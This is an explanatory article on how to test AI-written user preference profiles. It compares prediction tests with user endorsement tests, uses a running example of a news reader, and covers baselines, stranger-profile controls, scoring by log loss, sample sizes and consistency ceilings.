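# Predictive accuracy and user endorsement as tests of a written preference profile

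## What a written preference profile is, and the two ways to test it

A written preference profile is a short, plain-language text that describes what one person prefers or values so that an AI system can act on it. It may be a description, a list of rules or a personal "constitution". Language models now write such texts in mass-market products. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that condenses a ChatGPT user's past conversations into a memory and shows the user a summary of it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that infers people's interests from their activity, lists them in plain words on Instagram, and lets people add or suppress entries.

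A profile can be wrong about the person it describes, and a system that acts on it will repeat the error in whatever it picks, writes or recommends. There are two ways to check for such errors. A prediction test measures whether the profile helps a model predict choices the person made that weren't used to write the profile. In an endorsement test, the person reads the profile and says whether they accept it.

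### From conversation to profile

A language model extracts a written preference profile from a record of what the person said and did. For an assistant, this record is mostly the transcript of past chats, although ChatGPT can also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, the participant's own account of how an AI should behave, and earlier conversations with the participant's ratings of the replies. GPT-4o wrote a brief profile from these, and the researchers placed it in another model's system prompt, which holds the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Deployed products typically personalise in much the same way, by putting context about the user into the system prompt.

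The reader model is the model that receives the profile and applies it to new cases. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) call it the decoder and the model that writes the profile the encoder. Their encoder turned a sample of a person's ratings into a paragraph about that person's values, and their decoder used the paragraph to predict the person's other ratings. On four large datasets, the best profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Usable information is the drop in the decoder's prediction error when it is told something about the rater.

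Some systems avoid that loss by not extracting a profile, but this leaves the person with nothing short to check. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had people talk through their reactions to an AI agent's behaviour, then gave the whole dialogue to the model that judged new cases.

Take an invented reader, Maya, who talks most days with a news assistant. In September she asks it for the contracts behind a story about a council housing scheme, and complains that a summary left out who had signed them. She follows two or three political rows as they unfold. She asks for one football result because her nephew wants to know it, and she mentions that she reads on the train to work. From these talks a language model writes six sentences:

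> Maya prefers long investigative reports to summaries. She closely follows housing and transport policy in her city. She trusts articles that link to documents or data more than those that rely on unnamed sources. She likes to keep up with political scandals. She enjoys football coverage. She has about ten minutes to read on weekday mornings.

These claims are of different kinds. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) separate values (what a person deems important) from beliefs (what they take to be true) and preferences (what they select over something else). The sentence about documents and data is partly a belief about which articles are reliable, and the one about weekday mornings only states a fact about Maya's day. The football sentence is based on a single question she asked for somebody else.

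The profile also doesn't say how to weigh its preferences when they conflict. Suppose that at twenty to eight on a Tuesday the assistant can offer Maya a 6,000-word investigation into the housing contracts or a 200-word summary of it. Her profile's opening sentence favours the investigation and its closing sentence favours the summary, so the reader model has to choose its own weighting. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about lists of principles in general, calling such a list "not yet an executable decision rule". The paper describes three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator works out which option each principle favours in a given case, and an executor combines those votes into a choice. A prediction score therefore measures the profile and its reader model together, and a report that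 Maya's profile "predicts well" means little unless it names the model.

### Why text and not numbers

Recommender systems commonly store a person's tastes as an embedding, a long list of numbers fitted to past behaviour. Maya couldn't tell from reading hers that the system has classed her as a football fan. The case for replacing the numbers with language goes back to *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that a system write a summary of each user's interests and recommend from that summary alone.

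The proposal has two conditions. The summary must stay within a fixed length, because a longer text captures more about a person but is harder to check. The recommender must use only the summary, because otherwise people would be correcting a text that only partly determines what they get. Some products do not meet the second condition. OpenAI tells users that the memory summary is a high-level view and may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. In such a system, Maya could approve all six sentences and still receive news chosen using details she never saw.

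The first advantage of a written profile is that readers can correct it. Radlinski and colleagues give the example of an imagined film viewer whose draft profile includes a dislike of romantic comedies. After the viewer edits that line to allow for "more refined" ones and adds a few other remarks, *Roman Holiday* replaces *The Waterboy* in the recommendations. A written profile can also include aspirations, which a record of past behaviour cannot.

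People can also move a written profile to another system. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users can give another assistant to get a list of everything it has stored about them. The user pastes the list into Claude, which turns it into memory entries. The feature is experimental, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so a profile like Maya's might lose some sentences. The reader model would also be new, so anyone who wants to know how well the profile predicts with that model has to run the prediction test again.

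### The prediction test

The tester first sets aside some of the person's choices, called held-out choices, so that the model writing the profile never sees them. The reader model then receives the profile and the options the person faced, and predicts what the person chose. The score is some measure of agreement between predictions and choices. It counts in the profile's favour only if it beats a baseline, the score the same reader model gets without the profile. Maya's profile comes from her talks in September, so her held-out choices could be the articles she opened in October, out of those the assistant offered her. The test measures how well the profile and this reader model together predict what Maya does.

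*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of learning preferences by conversation and scoring the result in this way. Most of its 388 participants spent five minutes answering questions or judging examples from GPT-4, while comparison groups labelled existing articles or wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. Participants and GPT-4 then separately judged the same unseen cases in one of three areas: whether the participant would like to read a given article, whether it would be ethical to steal a loaf of bread in a given situation, and whether a given email address should count as valid. The score was based on the probability GPT-4 assigned to the participant's actual answer. In all three areas, GPT-4 predicted participants' answers better after the conversations than without them, though for email addresses only one of the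 three styles of questioning gave a statistically significant gain.

In that experiment, GPT-4 made its predictions from the full transcript, so the scores reflect the conversations rather than any profile that a model might have distilled from them. The participants who judged articles were asked only whether they would like to read them. A held-out choice can be a click, a purchase, a rating or an answer to a question, and a profile that predicts Maya's answers about articles may be worse at predicting which articles she opens.

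### The endorsement test

To test endorsement, the tester shows Maya the profile and records whether she accepts it, as a whole or claim by claim. This test doesn't use a reader model. Radlinski and colleagues described a similar standard when they wrote that a profile's statements should ideally be ones users would choose to describe themselves, or would agree with if shown them.

Researchers have asked people to judge these profiles in different ways. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), Sguerra, Epure and colleagues at the music service Deezer asked 64 people "How well does the following description match your music taste?", with answers on a seven-point scale. They also ran the profiles through a recommender, so the study includes both kinds of test. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then spend two hours going over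 what a model had inferred about their values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) cites participants' overwhelming endorsement of the written "values cards" they helped produce as evidence that the process is legitimate.

When Maya says "yes" to a sentence in such a test, she may be endorsing it as a description, meaning that it is true of her, or as an instruction, meaning that she wants the assistant to apply it when choosing her news. The difference is easy to miss because the same sentence can be endorsed in either sense, and often nobody asks which one the person meant.

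A profile can pass either test and fail the other. Maya may admit that she follows political scandals and still not want more of them. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommender systems, takes a similar example from Schuster and Lazar, in which a person who is susceptible to clickbait may well prefer not to be. This is a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own inclinations. Clicks cannot reveal it, so a system meant to respect it will almost certainly have to ask the user.

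A person can also want a claim applied even though it is not true of them, or not yet true. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons for editing a profile that have little to do with fixing mistakes. Someone may want to form better habits, rule out scenes they find distressing, or pick a film to watch with children.

Meta's system separates inferred interests from declared ones. The model can add an inferred interest to the profile only if the user's own history supports it. Users can declare interests without such support, and the system does not treat these declarations as evidence about past behaviour. Declarations and suppressions also take precedence over later inferences. In an illustration by Guo and colleagues, a user suppresses "Reality TV" and adds "Painting", and neither edit necessarily means that the inferred profile was inaccurate. The researchers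 asked 393 people to review the accuracy of the displayed interests, and they rated about 88.5% accurate. This is a good result for endorsement as description, but it does not measure how many of those people wanted the feed to keep serving the interests they had confirmed.

If Maya accepts "prefers long investigative reports to summaries" as a description, her choices in October can show that she is mistaken about herself. Those choices can't count against her answer if she accepts the sentence as an instruction, because someone may want long reports precisely because they keep opening summaries.

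### Four possible outcomes

A claim in a profile can pass both tests, only one, or neither. Suppose Maya's October choices and her verdicts come out as follows.

| | Maya accepts the claim | Maya rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **It predicts her choices** | Housing and transport: she opens nearly every such story and calls the sentence true of her. | Political scandals: she opens these stories, but doesn't want the assistant to choose them for her. |
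| **It does not predict her choices** | Long investigative reports: she calls the sentence true of her, and on most days opens the summary. | Football: she opens no match reports, and says that she only asked for her nephew. |

The experiment by Li and colleagues produced a real example similar to the long-reports case. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted an address ending in .edu. The rule failed on this simple case even though the participant had written it in their own words. A year earlier, Radlinski and colleagues had warned that what people say they prefer may be inconsistent with what they select.

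A tester could have caught the football sentence without either test by checking the September transcript, which contains only one question about one match. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar check of whether each interest in a profile has enough support in the person's recorded behaviour. This helps filter out invented claims, but it cannot replace the other two tests. The transcript gives the scandals sentence plenty of support, yet Maya doesn't want the assistant to act on it. Her complaint about the summary gives the long-reports sentence some support, but that sentence fails to predict what she opens.

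The table sorts single claims, but testers often score a whole profile or show it to the user all at once. Maya's six sentences together might beat the baseline comfortably because of the housing sentence alone, even if the football sentence adds nothing or makes the predictions slightly worse. Maya might also approve a paragraph that sounds broadly like her, but reject two of its sentences if asked about each one separately.

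## How to test whether a profile predicts later choices

Suppose Maya's tester has records of 60 occasions in October when the assistant offered Maya two stories and she opened one. The tester gives the reader model her September profile, and the model predicts which story she opened in each pair. Counting the correct predictions is easier than ruling out the ways a model can score well even with a poor profile.

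### Split the choices by time

One way to hold out choices is to pick them at random, as Sorensen and colleagues did with each rater's ratings. That suited their question of how well a paragraph can stand in for a set of ratings. Random selection suits Maya's assistant less well, because the assistant will write a profile now and use it next month. Suppose the row over the housing contracts ran from 20 September to 10 October. A random split across both months would put stories about the row on both sides, so a profile that mentioned it would easily predict choices about the held-out stories, even though that part of the profile might be useless by November.

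A split by time avoids this. Everything before a cut-off date can go into the profile, and only later choices count towards the score. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied this rule strictly in *Less Is Personal*. They studied models that personalise by retrieving a user's past records and pasting them into the prompt. Their "profiles" are therefore selections of raw records, but the same precautions apply to written profiles. For each test case, they used only records with earlier timestamps, then removed exact and near duplicates of the case itself. News also needs the second step, because a story Maya opened on 30 September may reappear on 2 October under a new headline.

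Answers can also leak into a profile when its source material covers the same subjects as the test. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and had models predict the same people's survey answers. They dropped survey questions that overlapped substantively with the interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. A profile can reasonably record what a person said, but a tester should know how much of a good score comes from looking answers up.

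Two more precautions are specific to profiles. If the tester tries three prompts for writing the profile and keeps whichever scores best on the October choices, those choices can no longer provide an independent test because they were used to select the profile. It is safer to compare versions on separate data, such as choices from the last week of September, and to use the October data only once. The assistant should also run without the profile during October, because otherwise the profile affects which stories Maya can choose from.

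### Keep the reader model fixed

A prediction score depends on both the profile and the model that reads it, so the tester should use the model that will apply the profile in practice and change only the profile between conditions. Liu and colleagues' no-profile prompt, for example, kept the same instructions and the same markers that would have surrounded the records.

The order of the options needs the same care. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that swapping two candidate replies changed their evaluator's verdict in 9.3% of comparisons in *UXBench Pro*, a benchmark for personalised assistants. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Maya's tester can do the same with each pair of stories.

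Sorensen and colleagues used the same type of model throughout but fine-tuned a separate copy of the decoder for each condition: profiles, demographics, raw ratings, and no information about the rater. They trained on half the raters and tested on the other half. Fine-tuning each copy separately makes the comparison fairer, because each can learn to use the information it receives. A company that will deploy an off-the-shelf model only needs to know how much the profile helps that model as it is, so it should test the model without fine-tuning.

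### Choose the baselines

The reader model correctly predicts Maya's choice in 42 of 60 pairs (70%) with her profile and in 36 (60%) without it. It can do better than chance without the profile because some stories attract nearly everyone, and predicting those choices requires no information about Maya.

Results from Park and colleagues show how accurate predictions can be with only this kind of general knowledge. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, random guessing was right 35% of the time, and always giving the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. A model given each person's demographics reached 60.4%. The full interview raised accuracy to 69.4%, and a bullet-point summary of the interview, the condition closest to a written profile, reached 68.7%. But in a set of economic games with real money, the interviews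 gave no advantage over predicting the sample mean for everyone. Both had an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A demographic baseline is worth running because demographic information is easy to collect. If Maya's age, education and city predict her choices as well as a six-sentence profile drawn from a month of conversation, the conversations have added little predictive accuracy.

Another kind of baseline gives the reader model the September transcripts themselves. These would probably predict better than the profile, which only summarizes them, and the gap is then the accuracy lost by using a text short enough for Maya to check. More text does not always help, though. Liu and colleagues found that their overall quality index peaked at five retrieved records and fell at ten.

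A profile may improve only slightly on the no-profile baseline because it is poor, or because the person's tastes are close to what the model assumes about everyone. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn sets of choices between two texts into short lists of principles, which they then tested on unseen choices. On ordinary crowd preferences, a model did about as well without a list as with one. The researchers then reversed every choice to simulate an annotator who prefers what most people reject. In a run with 324 choices for writing the principles and 324 for testing them, agreement with the reversed choices rose from 34% without the list to 61% with it. A profile of someone with conventional tastes can therefore be entirely accurate and still add almost nothing to the score.

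### Why the test needs a stranger's profile

Beating the no-profile baseline shows that the added text helps, but not that it helps because it is about Maya. Almost any profile of a news reader will prompt the model to consider topic, length and sourcing, and that alone might improve its predictions.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, describe an extreme version of the problem, in which simulated survey answers that match a group's real answers overall are reassigned at random among its members. The group totals stay the same, so a tester who looked only at those would not notice that the answers now contain no information about any individual.

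The remedy is to replace Maya's profile with another person's and rerun the test. With a stranger's profile, the reader model gets 37 of the 60 pairs right, one more than with no profile. With Maya's own profile, it gets six more pairs right than with no profile and five more than with the stranger's, which suggests that most of the gain depends on the profile being hers.

How hard this control is depends on which stranger is chosen. Liu and colleagues ran several versions and measured how much each raised the probability of the user's real output, compared with using no records. The gains below are in log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word).

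| What the reader model received | Gain over no records |
|---|---|
| The user's own records | 0.041 |
| Closely matched records from other users | 0.024 |
| Records with the users' actions shuffled | 0.018 |
| Records from random other users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

The matched records came from other users who had dealt with similar material. The researchers matched them on features such as content, length and relevance to the request, but not on what the other user did next. These records kept nearly 60% of the gain, which means more than half of the apparent personalisation came from having a relevant example, whoever had produced it. Swapping in another user's whole profile kept only about an eighth of the gain, so a tester who ran only that control would have attributed much more of the gain to personalisation.

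For Maya, an easy stranger would be an angler in another country, and a hard one would be a neighbour who also follows housing and transport. If her profile predicts her choices better than the neighbour's profile does, it has captured something more specific than an interest in local news. It makes sense to run both comparisons and average each over several people, because any single stranger may happen to resemble her.

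A well-chosen profile of someone else sometimes predicts a person's choices about as well as their own profile does. Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles written for individual raters, selected eight, and assigned each rater whichever of the eight best fitted their known ratings. On two datasets, one of US political opinions and one of judgements about toxic language, this predicted roughly as well as giving every rater their own profile. People may fall into a few types on such questions, so that a profile accurate for one person is also accurate for many others. Such a profile is still useful, but nobody should describe it as a portrait of an individual.

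Hong and colleagues ran two related controls in *UXBench Pro*. Their profiles are coarse, with seven coded facets such as age band, region, the price of the user's phone and how often the user gives feedback. In one experiment, an evaluator model compared replies that an assistant had written with and without the user's profile. The evaluator preferred the unpersonalised reply 62.5% of the time when it saw no profile and 54.8% of the time when it saw the true one. A scrambled profile removed 57% of this drop, so the other 43% did not depend on matching the profile to the right user.

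The other experiment used 800 pairs of replies, where real users had picked one reply from each pair. The evaluator's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.9% when it was given the users' profiles. Inserting a placebo with no meaningful content changed accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facets changed it by 7.26 points, so the evaluator was clearly responding to the profile's content. But an empty placebo can only rule out an effect of the format, so it can't replace a believable profile of the wrong person.

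Findeis and colleagues tried the swap on two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from different models. Each user's principles improved predictions of that user's own choices but transferred poorly to the other's. This illustrates the method but is weak evidence, because the researchers picked two people with differing tastes, had only 9 choices from one user and 12 from the other, and tested the principles on the same choices that had produced them.

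### Score by accuracy and by log loss

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the person chose the option the model favoured. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how confident the model was. Suppose Maya opened a story on bus fares. The reader model gave that story a 55% chance without the profile and a 90% chance with it. Both predictions count as correct, so accuracy does not improve.

Log loss is the average, over all pairs, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option Maya chose. Lower scores are better. The bus story scores 0.60 without the profile and 0.11 with it, while a model that always gives 50% scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply: if the model had given the bus story only a 10% chance, the score would have been 2.30. In the long run, a model gets its best score by giving the probabilities that the evidence supports.

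Log loss requires probabilities from the reader model. The tester can use the model's output probabilities for the two answers or ask the model to state them. Park and colleagues asked for stated probabilities for 200 of their participants and used the Brier score, which averages squared errors and penalizes confident mistakes less than log loss does. With either kind of probability, a poor log loss can mean that the model is badly calibrated, so that it is right less often (or more often) than its confidence implies. If the profile improves accuracy but worsens log loss, overconfidence is the likely cause, and the tester can correct for it using the September choices set aside for comparing versions.

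### How much of the raw record a profile keeps

Sorensen and colleagues built their measure of a profile's value on log loss. Write H(Y | X) for the decoder's average held-out loss when it sees only the item X and must predict the rating Y. Write H(Y | X, V) for its loss when it also sees the profile V. The usable information in the profile is the difference, the fall in loss once the decoder has read it:

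> I(V) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, V)

The same subtraction, applied to the raw examples E from which the encoder wrote the profile, gives their usable information, I(E). The share of that information that the profile preserves is I(V) / I(E).

To illustrate the ratio, suppose the loss is 0.90 with no information about the rater, 0.80 with the raw examples and 0.83 with the profile. The examples reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.07, so the profile keeps 70% of the information. But the examples remove only about 11% of the original loss and the profile about 8%, so a profile can preserve most of the information in the examples and still leave the person's choices largely unpredictable.

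The researchers ran this test on six datasets, covering US opinions, UK opinions, hate speech, toxicity, moral judgements and preferences between chatbot replies. The UK opinion and chatbot preference datasets had fewer than 10,000 ratings each and gave noisy results. On the other four, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the usable information. Raw examples generally predicted best, followed by profiles and then demographics. For US political opinion, however, the demographics included party affiliation and beat the profiles. Results also depended on which model wrote the profiles. On the toxicity data, profiles from two smaller models gave no significant improvement over having no information about the rater.

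This is good evidence that a paragraph can hold most of what a set of past ratings reveals. It is less direct evidence about people's later choices, because the split was random and the held-out ratings were of the same kind as those the profile was based on. In the moral-judgement dataset, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate annotator, which leaves three large datasets in which the profiles describe people.

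### Maya's result

Her profile beat the baseline 42 to 36. To judge whether the difference could be luck, the tester needs to know how the two sets of predictions overlap.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Profile right** | 31 | 11 |
| **Profile wrong** | 5 | 13 |

The two conditions were both right or both wrong on 44 pairs, so those pairs give no evidence about which is more accurate. Of the other 16, the profile condition got 11 right and the baseline got the remaining 5. If the profile made no difference to accuracy, each of the 16 would be equally likely to favor either condition. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5, in either direction, would then be 2 × 6,885 / 65,536, or about 0.21. This is the exact two-sided McNemar test, which Hong and colleagues also used to check the effect of profiles on their 800 pairs.

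A p-value of 0.21 means that a gap this large would occur about one time in five even if the profile were useless. This doesn't show that the profile is useless, because an approximate 95% interval for the gain runs from 3 points worse than the baseline to 23 points better. The October data are therefore compatible with either a harmful profile or an excellent one.

How many choices would settle it? Call the share of pairs on which the two conditions differ b, here 16/60 or 0.267, and the gain d, here 0.10. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size at the usual 5% level, the standard approximation is:

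> n = (1.96 × √b + 0.84 × √(b − d²))² / d²

This comes to about 207, so Maya's tester needs roughly 200 choices. At 60 a month, collecting them would take about three and a half months, and her interests may have changed by then. Smaller gains take far more choices to detect, about 2,300 for a gain of three points with the same b. This matters because personal data can bring only small gains, as it did on the chat preferences in PRISM.

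Most testers will therefore have to pool many people, which tests whether this way of writing profiles works on average, not whether one person's profile does. They should then treat each person, rather than each choice, as the unit of analysis, because one person's choices resemble each other. Liu and colleagues resampled whole users to calculate their uncertainty for this reason. Similarly, ten choices Maya makes during one political row are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Log loss may help a little, because it also uses the pairs on which both conditions predicted correctly but with different confidence.

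The five pairs that the profile got wrong and the baseline got right are worth examining. Personal information often makes some results worse while improving others. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best fixed number of records still made the output worse than no records in 23.2% of cases. In Maya's profile, the sentence about long investigative reports is the obvious one to suspect. The tester can delete that sentence, run all 60 pairs again, and do the same for each of the other five sentences. With so few pairs, the results can only suggest which sentences to ask Maya about, but they give some idea of which claims contribute to the profile's overall score.

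### How high the score could go

Maya isn't perfectly consistent, so nobody could predict her choices perfectly, and 70% is closer to the best possible score than it sounds. To measure her consistency, the tester shows her each of the 60 pairs of headlines again two weeks after she first chose and asks which story she would open. She gives the same answer on 51, so her retest agreement is 85%.

A model can score above 85%, because retest agreement compares two choices that may each depart from Maya's favourite, while a prediction is compared with only one. Suppose that on every pair Maya has a favourite, which she picks 92% of the time. Her two answers will match when she picks the favourite both times or neither time, which happens about 85% of the time. A model that always names the favourite will be right 92% of the time.

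The general case takes a few lines. For each pair, let q be the probability that Maya picks her favourite of the two, so that q lies between 0.5 and 1. Let d now stand for 2q − 1, the strength of her leaning, which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a certainty. Two independent answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals (1 + d²)/2. The best possible predictor always names the favourite and is right with probability q, which equals (1 + d)/2. Averaging over all the pairs gives:

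> retest agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2
>
> best possible accuracy = (1 + average of d) / 2

An agreement of 0.85 means the average of d² is 0.70, so the average of d must be between 0.70 and 0.837. The lower limit holds because d is never more than 1, so d² is never more than d. The upper limit is √0.70, because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. The best accuracy is therefore between 85% and 91.8%.

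The true ceiling depends on how Maya's inconsistency is spread across the pairs. It is 85% if she is certain about 70% of them and chooses at random on the rest, and about 92% if she is slightly and equally unreliable on all of them. Real people are probably somewhere in between.

A fairer measure of her profile's gain is its share of the possible improvement from the baseline to the ceiling. The baseline scored 60%, so there were 25 points to gain if the ceiling is 85%, and 31.8 if it is about 92%. The profile gained 10, which is 40% of the possible improvement with the lower ceiling and 31% with the higher one. Both percentages are uncertain because the ten-point gain is uncertain. The 85% is also an estimate, and with 60 repeats, her true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 92%. The derivation also assumes that her second answer is independent of her first. Agreement will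 look too high if she remembers what she picked, and too low if her tastes have changed in the fortnight.

Researchers often divide accuracy by retest agreement instead. Wang and colleagues cite Twin-2K-500, a dataset for simulating survey respondents, whose simulations reached 71.7% accuracy, reported as about 87.7% of the human retest benchmark. This ratio includes the accuracy that the baseline already achieves. In the study by Park and colleagues, people agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks, so the interview summaries, at 68.7% accuracy, achieved 86% of human consistency. But predicting the most common answer for everyone achieved 75% by the same calculation. When survey questions have more than two options, the highest possible accuracy lies between the agreement rate and its square root, here between 79.5% and 89%. The summaries therefore achieved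 between 31% and 47% of the possible improvement over predicting the most common answer, which is a good result but far below 86%.

People are more consistent in some choices than in others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected people's preferences between two replies to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with their personal memories and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 of these judgements after three days and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for preferences they had first called strong and 58.6% for slight ones. Asking how strongly someone prefers an option is therefore an easy way to find the pairs that nobody could predict well.

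The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences, and their best one was right 72.8% of the time. By the formulas above, the ceiling for those pairs could be as high as 85%, so the model may have more room to improve than a comparison with 73.9% suggests. The 85% estimate is rough, since it comes from 46 repeats and participants could also answer "about the same". Dropping the slight preferences also means the score covers only choices people felt strongly about, while an assistant has to handle the others too.

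A similar gap appears when the target is a panel's verdict instead of one person's. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers compared AI-generated designs in pairs, and the average designer matched the panel's verdict 74.1% of the time. A model could in principle reach 76.7% by always naming the majority's choice and guessing only where the panel was split. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect, because it most likely means that test answers have leaked into training. Maya's tester can use her ceiling in the same way. If a profile predicted 97% of her October choices, the tester would first check whether the profile included information from October.

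## What a good prediction score leaves unproved

Suppose Maya's tester collects 200 choices, and her profile beats both the no-profile baseline and the neighbour's profile by ten points. That would be good evidence that the six sentences help this reader model predict which stories she opens, but it would not show that they are true of her. The predictions may have depended on assumptions built into the reader model, a very different text might have scored just as well, and some of the choices may reflect how the assistant presented the stories more than what Maya wanted.

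### The score depends on the reader as well as the profile

A shorter profile might have only two rules: Maya prefers stories about housing, and she prefers shorter stories. For each of ten pairs of stories, the table shows which story each rule favours and which one Maya opened.

| Number of pairs | Housing rule | Length rule | Maya opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Housing story | Same story | Housing story |
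| 2 | Housing story | Other story | Housing story |
| 1 | Housing story | Other story | Other story |
| 1 | Housing story | Does not apply | Housing story |
| 3 | Does not apply | Shorter story | Shorter story |
| 1 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Either |

Clifford and colleagues describe a single rule by its coverage, the share of cases to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those cases in which it favours the option the person chose. The housing rule covers 6 of the 10 pairs and is right on 5 of them, so its coverage is 60% and its accuracy is 83%. The length rule covers 8 pairs and is right on 6, so its coverage is 80% and its accuracy is 75%.

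These figures don't show what the profile predicts for the three pairs on which its rules conflict, because that depends on composition, the way the reader combines the rules. A reader that puts housing first gets 8 of the 9 covered pairs right, and one that puts length first gets 7. The scores are close, but the two readers disagree on those three pairs, and nothing in the profile shows which one applies it correctly.

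Clifford and colleagues measured this disagreement on three datasets of choices between chatbot replies (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), using six language models on each. The models derived principles by Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced. A model proposes principles that would explain each choice separately. The program then removes near-duplicates, has the model apply each remaining principle to all the choices, and keeps the principles that best match what people chose. Clifford and colleagues selected 30 principles for each list, then applied the same list to held-out choices in several ways.

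In one method, a language model judge read the whole list of principles and picked a reply. In another, a model decided which reply each principle favoured, and the reply with the most votes won. The judge and the majority vote picked the same reply in 73.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if both had picked at random. The judge matched people's choices 64.5% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 60.7% of the time.

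Poor principles were part of the problem. In one run, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training choices (0.4%), and the median accuracy was 100%. The principles' average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 59.4% on held-out choices. The researchers therefore tried a refined procedure, which discards weak candidates early and rewrites mediocre ones after showing the model where they succeed and fail. Some of the resulting principles include exceptions, such as one that favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

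Similar accuracy scores don't show that two methods apply the same rule. With refined principles, the judge was right in 65.5% of cases and the majority vote in 64.6%, but they picked the same reply in 78.4% of cases. In the other 21.6%, exactly one of them was right, so each must have been right about half the time.

Clifford and colleagues suggest that a judge given vague principles fills the gaps with its own background preferences, so some of its accuracy comes from the model and not from the principles. Maya's profile mentions that she has ten minutes to read on weekday mornings. A reader model that already tends to predict summaries for commuters will use that sentence to predict her Tuesday choices well, although the profile never links summaries to her short mornings. Comparing the score with the no-profile baseline doesn't remove this effect, because the baseline model has no information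 that she is short of time.

Models also disagree about what a single principle means. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a case, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones, so the refined wording hardly helped. When a single model applied the original principles repeatedly, its judgments matched 80.5% of the time. Most of the disagreement between models is therefore the same inconsistency found within one model, but about eight percentage points seem to come from models interpreting the same words differently.

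A weak reader can also make an informative profile look useless, so a poor score doesn't show that a profile is false. In a smaller run of their reversed-choices experiment, Findeis and colleagues gave the same principles to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o matched 66% of the test choices, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance. Models from Anthropic's Claude family did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, though they also lost some accuracy.

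Maya's tester can look for this problem by scoring the profile with a second reader model and examining the pairs on which the prediction changes. Clifford and colleagues recommend flagging these unstable cases so that people can revise the principles behind them. In Maya's profile, the revision might be a seventh sentence about which of her preferences should take priority when she is on the train.

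### Different profiles can predict equally well

Suppose the assistant has also offered Maya two summaries of the same story on 20 occasions. One was always short and direct, and the other was longer because it was full of phrases such as "it appears that" and "some sources suggest". Maya picked the short, direct one 17 times. "Maya likes brevity" and "Maya dislikes hedging" both predict those 17 choices, so both rules score 85%. They would still have the same score after another 2,000 pairs of this kind.

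The difference matters when the assistant summarises a medical trial with uncertain results. If Maya likes brevity but the assistant believes she dislikes hedging, it may mislead her by cutting the uncertainty when it should cut something else.

To separate the two rules, the tester needs a pair in which the shorter summary is the hedged one:

> A: The council may have overpaid for the housing contracts, some documents suggest.
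>
> B: The council overpaid for the housing contracts. It paid more for the work than the work was worth, and documents prove it.

The brevity rule predicts A and the hedging rule predicts B. If each rule is right 85% of the time, Maya is about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as likely to choose B under the hedging rule as under the brevity rule. A second choice of the same kind raises the ratio to about 32. For the original 20 pairs, the ratio is exactly 1, because both rules gave the same probability to each choice she made.

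Even then, Maya might choose B because she enjoys firm accusations against the council. The tester can rule out only the explanations somebody has thought of, and may need a new kind of pair for each.

Clifford and colleagues found a real case of two different texts that predict about equally well. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each derived a list of principles from the PRISM data, and the lists matched 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices. DeepSeek's list included attention to relationships and understanding of the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. The researchers picked this example because the scores were so close, which means it shows that such ties happen but not how often. Each model also applied its own list, so the comparison varied the model as well as the text.

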